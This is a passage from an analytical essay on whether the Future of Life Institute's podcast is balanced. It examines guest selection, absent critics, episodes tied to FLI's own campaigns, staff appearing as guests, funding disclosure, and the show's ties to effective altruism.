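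Listeners also hear sceptical arguments from guests who reject them. In May 2023 Yampolskiy discussed objections to AI safety with Docker. As one of the most pessimistic people in the field, he presumably knew the objections well, but he was also likely to choose the versions he could answer.

The clearest recent case is the April 2026 episode *Why AI Is Not a Normal Technology*, with the forecaster Peter Wildeford. Its title reverses that of *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will transform society gradually, as electricity did. They say companies and institutions take years to change how they work, so people will have time to adapt and keep control.

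Wildeford disagreed, and also denied that AI was a bubble. He and Docker spent about nine minutes on the "normal technology" question, and at some point discussed delays in adoption, which are central to Narayanan and Kapoor's case. The show notes link to Wildeford's blog but not to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. It is fair to invite a critic of a published argument, but neither Narayanan nor Kapoor seems to have been on the show to defend it.

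LeCun was treated similarly. In 2020, listeners heard his argument about stupid companies only in an anecdote told by Russell, who ended with his own reply.

### Who has not been on

Like LeCun, Narayanan and Kapoor, the well-known critics Melanie Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender do not appear to have been guests since at least July 2021. Mitchell, who studies AI and human reasoning, shares LeCun's doubt that AI threatens humanity's existence. Gebru and Bender object that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from the harm AI does now, such as discrimination and the exploitation of workers.

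This doesn't show that FLI never invited them. FLI does not publish its invitations, and some of these critics might not want to appear on a podcast owned by an organisation they disagree with. FLI's leaders are willing to argue with at least two of them elsewhere. In 2023 Tegmark and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio publicly debated LeCun and Mitchell on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat.

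The absence of Gebru and Bender leaves a different sort of gap, because their complaint is about what deserves attention. Pinker and Russell did discuss biased algorithms in 2020, including an Amazon hiring system that rejected CVs containing the word "women's". Russell called the problem serious but technically manageable, Pinker pointed out that human judgement is biased too, and they moved on to weapons within a few minutes.

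## Does the show promote FLI's campaigns or an effective altruist outlook?

The podcast has promoted FLI's campaigns since its early years, and did so more often in 2026. The case that it promotes effective altruism (EA) is weaker. Plenty of guests have come from EA organisations, but FLI has moved towards positions and allies that many effective altruists would not choose.

Hardly anyone has publicly criticised the podcast itself. Most critics were writing about FLI, AI safety groups in general or the study of existential risk, and only some of their arguments apply to an interview show.

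### What listeners have complained about

The podcast statistics site Chartable collected 21 listener reviews from 2017 to 2024, and only two contain a complaint. In September 2020, a British listener wrote that the guests were great but that the host, then Perry, didn't steer the conversation as well as he could. The other is the May 2024 review about "LessWrong nerds", which makes fun of a word that sounds much like "FOOM", a nickname for an AI system improving itself very fast. The reviewer had probably just heard Liron Shapira, who spent more than seven minutes on FOOM.

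Neither listener accuses the show of promoting FLI's campaigns. In 2019 an American reviewer praised it for avoiding "the noise of propaganda or fear mongering". FLI reprints only favourable reviews on its podcast page, as most publishers would. The show's 111 ratings from Apple users averaged 4.7 out of 5. But people who dislike a podcast tend to stop listening without reviewing it, so the ratings are poor evidence of whether it is biased.

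### Criticism of FLI and its allies

FLI's pause letter of March 2023 cited the 2021 "stochastic parrots" paper by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors, who wrote a well-known reply. They accused FLI of neglecting present harms, including the taking of people's data, the spread of synthetic text and images, and the growing power of a few firms. They blamed longtermism for these priorities. FLI answered in an FAQ about the letter that it was deeply concerned about present harms too.

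They were criticizing the letter, but their objection would also have applied to much of Docker's first year as host. It applies less now that he has made five episodes about chatbots and their users. In early 2024 he also spent nearly ten minutes discussing AI ethics and AI safety with the youth campaigner Sneha Revanur, and the Future of Life Institute called the divide between ethics and safety "illusory" in its notes. Still, none of the 2026 episodes seems to be mainly about discrimination or the people who label training data.

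AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies automated decision-making, argued in a position paper that talk of humanity's survival in longtermist debate draws attention to imagined catastrophes and away from immediate harms that are harder to count, though it can seem neutral because hardly anyone favours extinction. A host who is fair to every guest could still shift attention in this way through his choice of subjects.

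In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went further and attacked what they called the "TESCREAL bundle", an acronym for seven overlapping movements that include transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argued that people racing to build human-level AI and those warning that it could kill everyone share a utopian outlook descended from twentieth-century eugenics.

Some episodes fit this description, such as Sandberg's on how large a future civilisation could become. But FLI's recent slogans are about keeping the future human, which is close to the opposite of transhumanism. In January 2025 Docker interviewed Michael Baggot, a Catholic priest, about transhumanism and superintelligence. Even if Gebru and Torres are right about where these ideas came from, that doesn't settle whether advanced AI is dangerous.

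The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt has focused on funding. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) criticised a documentary that presents Tristan Harris as between pessimists and enthusiasts. FLI had given his Center for Humane Technology $500,000, partly for "messaging cohesion" among people worried about existential risk. She also thought viewers should know about the interviewees' more extreme positions, such as Leahy's call for a 20-year pause in AI development.

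FLI's podcast hardly softens Leahy's views. In November 2026 he spent more than five minutes discussing a legal ban on superintelligence, and FLI advertised his belief that AI could lead to human extinction. Weiss-Blatt's complaint about false balance does not fit the podcast either, since she objected to a film that presented Eliezer Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li as equals, and the podcast rarely sets opponents against each other in that way.

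Her point about money is more relevant. In *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, published by Freethink, she traced hundreds of organisations concerned with AI extinction to three funders, and argued that journalists should tell their audiences about this funding. FLI is a funder as well as a publisher, so it could reasonably tell listeners when it has given a guest money.

In February 2024, on AI Inside's *Follow the Funding of AI Doom*, she criticised the AI Impacts survey, which asks AI researchers, among other things, how likely human extinction is. This was the closest she came to the podcast's own material, because that spring Docker interviewed Katja Grace, who leads the survey. They spent about 18 minutes on the surveys and seven on the extinction predictions. No chapter title mentions the survey's weaknesses, though Docker may have asked about them.

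David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump, drew a much bigger conclusion from Weiss-Blatt's research, alleging that EA billionaires had paid for a $1 billion plot to manufacture distrust of AI, according to Fortune (2025). Weiss-Blatt could be right about the funding even if Sacks is wrong about why people distrust AI. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans working on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI, behind job losses and damage to relationships. Any effort by donors to frighten people about extinction therefore seems to have had little effect.

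Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who study existential risk, argued in their 2021 paper *Democratising Risk* that the field relied too heavily on one "techno-utopian" approach and needed a wider range of views. They said senior scholars had privately warned them that they could lose EA funding for voicing criticism, though Cremer and Kemp didn't know whether this fear was justified. William MacAskill, one of EA's founders, responded by offering to help fund critical work.

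A researcher who hopes for a grant from FLI has a reason to be agreeable on its show, similar to the one Cremer and Kemp describe, though they were not writing about podcasts. There is no public evidence that any guest has held back for this reason, but a guest who did would be unlikely to admit it.

### Episodes that came with a campaign

Conn was already covering FLI's campaigns in 2017. That spring, she interviewed Fihn and another campaigner about the UN treaty banning nuclear weapons, which governments were negotiating and FLI was supporting by gathering scientists' signatures. In July 2018, the month FLI launched a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, Conn released an episode on the killer robots debate. Perry continued to cover the subject until 2021, though his guests included Scharre, who had criticised FLI's film about it.

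Some episodes were announcements of FLI's own work rather than independent journalism. At the end of 2017, the FLI team reviewed its year in *Beneficial AI And Existential Hope In 2018* and discussed its AI principles and a coming grants competition. In October 2021, FLI devoted an episode to its new $25 million grants programme. Four months later, Aguirre and a colleague, Anna Yelizarova, explained the worldbuilding contest, spending 12 of their 33 minutes on rules, entries, deadlines and prizes.

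The pause campaign was a more serious test, because people disagreed strongly about it. In July 2023 the feed carried an interview with Jaan Tallinn, an investor and co-founder of FLI, partly about pausing large AI experiments. Early in 2024 Docker interviewed Holly Elmore, who organises protests for a pause. They spent about nine minutes on the risks of pausing, ten on China, and another nine on "hardware overhang", the worry that companies would keep accumulating chips during a pause and AI would leap ahead when it ended. Elmore made her case, but she also had to respond to the standard objections.

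The May 2024 episode on deepfakes was closer to plain campaigning. In the show notes, FLI linked to the Ban Deepfakes campaign and to its proposed amendments to legislation.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Keep the Future Human (with Anthony Aguirre)* (March 2025), Aguirre discussed his new essay, which makes the case for AI tools over systems that replace people. FLI also offered more than $100,000 in prizes for creative work that would bring the essay's ideas to a wider audience.

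Soares's episode came out that September, and in October FLI published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Soares was promoting his book and was an obvious guest for any AI podcast, so the timing is weak evidence that the show was promoting FLI's campaign. The February 2026 episode with Miotti is better evidence, because FLI's notes linked to Control AI's action page, job openings and tools for contacting lawmakers. Control AI is a separate organisation, but its campaign sought something FLI also wanted.

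By then FLI was organising much of its public work around the word "pro-human". Its recent projects include a Pro-Human AI Declaration, a Pro-Human Assembly and a campaign called Protect What's Human. In May 2026 Aguirre returned to discuss *A Better Path for AI*, and he and Docker spent 13 minutes on "pro-human tool AI" and another seven on defining the term. Tegmark spent the last 14 minutes of his November episode on the "pro-human movement". FLI has worked with *Foreign Policy* magazine and the Elders, a group of former world leaders, on The Elders' *ProHuman*, a separate podcast about governing AI.

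The episodes about chatbots and families suit this campaign. Ben Cumming, FLI's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI was the only issue on which Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were "fighting for the same thing". People who don't fear extinction may well worry about their children's attachment to a chatbot, which gives FLI a reason to discuss it.

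That doesn't mean FLI chose these guests to help the campaign. Turkle was writing about people's attachment to computers long before FLI existed, and by 2026 state governments were suing OpenAI over harm to children. Docker would have had good reason to cover the subject anyway. Many of that year's episodes, such as Prunkl's and Manheim's on testing AI systems, don't match any particular campaign.

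### FLI's own people as guests

In 2025, apparently only one of about 36 episodes featured a guest from FLI's staff or founders, when Aguirre appeared in March. Three of the first 15 episodes of 2026, up to 12 June, did so. Aguirre appeared in May, and Javorsky had two episodes, one of which was the reading of her essay on cancer. The 2026 count rises to four if it includes Oly Sourbut, a researcher at FLI's sister body, the Future of Life Foundation.

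Three of the five episodes released between 22 October and 2 December 2026 had FLI guests (Chita-Tegmark, Tegmark and Aguirre). The three episodes just before those five had outside guests, so counting from 29 September lowers the proportion to three of eight, which is still far above the rate for 2025.

The Future of Life Institute named all three as its founders or chief executive in the notes. Earlier in the year, FLI was less consistent. It mentioned Javorsky's job there in the notes to her interview but not in the notes to the reading, and it describes her on the podcast's website only as a physician-scientist. A listener who found the reading first might not have realised that she worked for the publisher.

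Outside guests' connections are harder to see. The notes to Leahy's November episode list no affiliation for him, although Weiss-Blatt links him to Control AI, which campaigns for the ban he was discussing. He may have mentioned the group in the interview. The full notes for the nine episodes from January to early April 2026 don't mention any grants from FLI, but FLI may not have funded any of those guests. FLI publishes information about its grants, so listeners could check, but few will look up a guest's funding.

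Docker is also in an awkward position when he interviews Aguirre, who runs the organisation that employs him. An interviewer from outside FLI would find it easier to challenge him. In Aguirre's two 2026 episodes, no chapter title clearly refers to an objection, whereas Elmore's had several about the problems with a pause. Chapter titles are a rough guide, though, and Docker may have challenged Aguirre within the chapters.

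FLI could fairly defend itself by pointing to the show's name. Nobody expects a trade union's magazine to give employers half its pages, and on a podcast that carries its name, FLI arguably owes listeners openness about its interests rather than neutrality. This defense works well for Aguirre's episodes, where his connection to FLI is plain. It would not excuse failing to disclose a grant to an outside guest, because listeners can't learn about the grant from the show's name.

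Neither Docker nor FLI appears to have publicly answered the charge that the podcast is advocacy. FLI used to tell listeners that the interviews did not necessarily represent its views, and restoring that disclaimer would help a little.

### How much of it is effective altruism?

Docker had seven guests between October and December 2022. Two of them, Cotra of Open Philanthropy and Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, then worked for organizations that had grown out of the effective altruism movement or relied heavily on its donors. Docker split each of their interviews into three, so they filled six of the 13 episodes.

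Three of the 14 guests in the first 15 episodes of 2026 qualify: Kidd of MATS, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, and Li-Lian Ang of BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI risks. Counting earlier jobs would add several more, such as Wildeford, who co-founded the EA research organisation Rethink Priorities. So EA is well represented on the show, but most guests in both periods came from elsewhere.

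The strongest evidence of an EA outlook comes from 2025. In August Docker interviewed Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, about preparing for human-level AI. In November he talked to MacAskill for two hours about essays on how to improve the long-run future, with chapters on population ethics, space governance and the danger of locking in bad values. The discussion was plainly longtermist. In the notes, FLI introduced MacAskill as a research fellow at Forethought and did not mention that he had helped to found EA, which many regular listeners would know but a newcomer would not.

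Many other episodes would be odd choices for someone who wanted to spread EA. Conn made a series on climate change, which effective altruists have usually given a lower priority because many other people already work on it. Docker's first guests were experts on nuclear weapons and nuclear winter, which effective altruists do care about, but Toon and Robock had studied the subject long before the movement existed. Baggot and Toscano raised religious and family concerns that have little to do with EA.

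FLI depends less on effective altruism's main donors than many AI safety groups do. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it several hundred million dollars. FLI does not mention effective altruism in its descriptions of the show. It does promise to explore humanity's "long-term survival and flourishing", a phrase that would appeal to longtermists but also to most other people.

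FLI also disagrees with many effective altruists about how to deal with AI companies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and 80,000 Hours has encouraged some of its readers to take safety jobs at leading laboratories. Both hoped that careful people could make those companies safer from within. FLI now wants to stop them from building superintelligence, and it has sought allies among populists on the left and right who have little in common with EA.

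FLI and effective altruists can also differ about AI systems. Many effective altruists worry that people will create conscious AI systems and treat them badly. MacAskill and Docker discussed moral errors and AI rights for about eight minutes, then spent nearly 13 on making deals with AI systems whose goals differ from ours. When Aguirre discussed AI rights a year later, he was more worried about people than about the AI systems.
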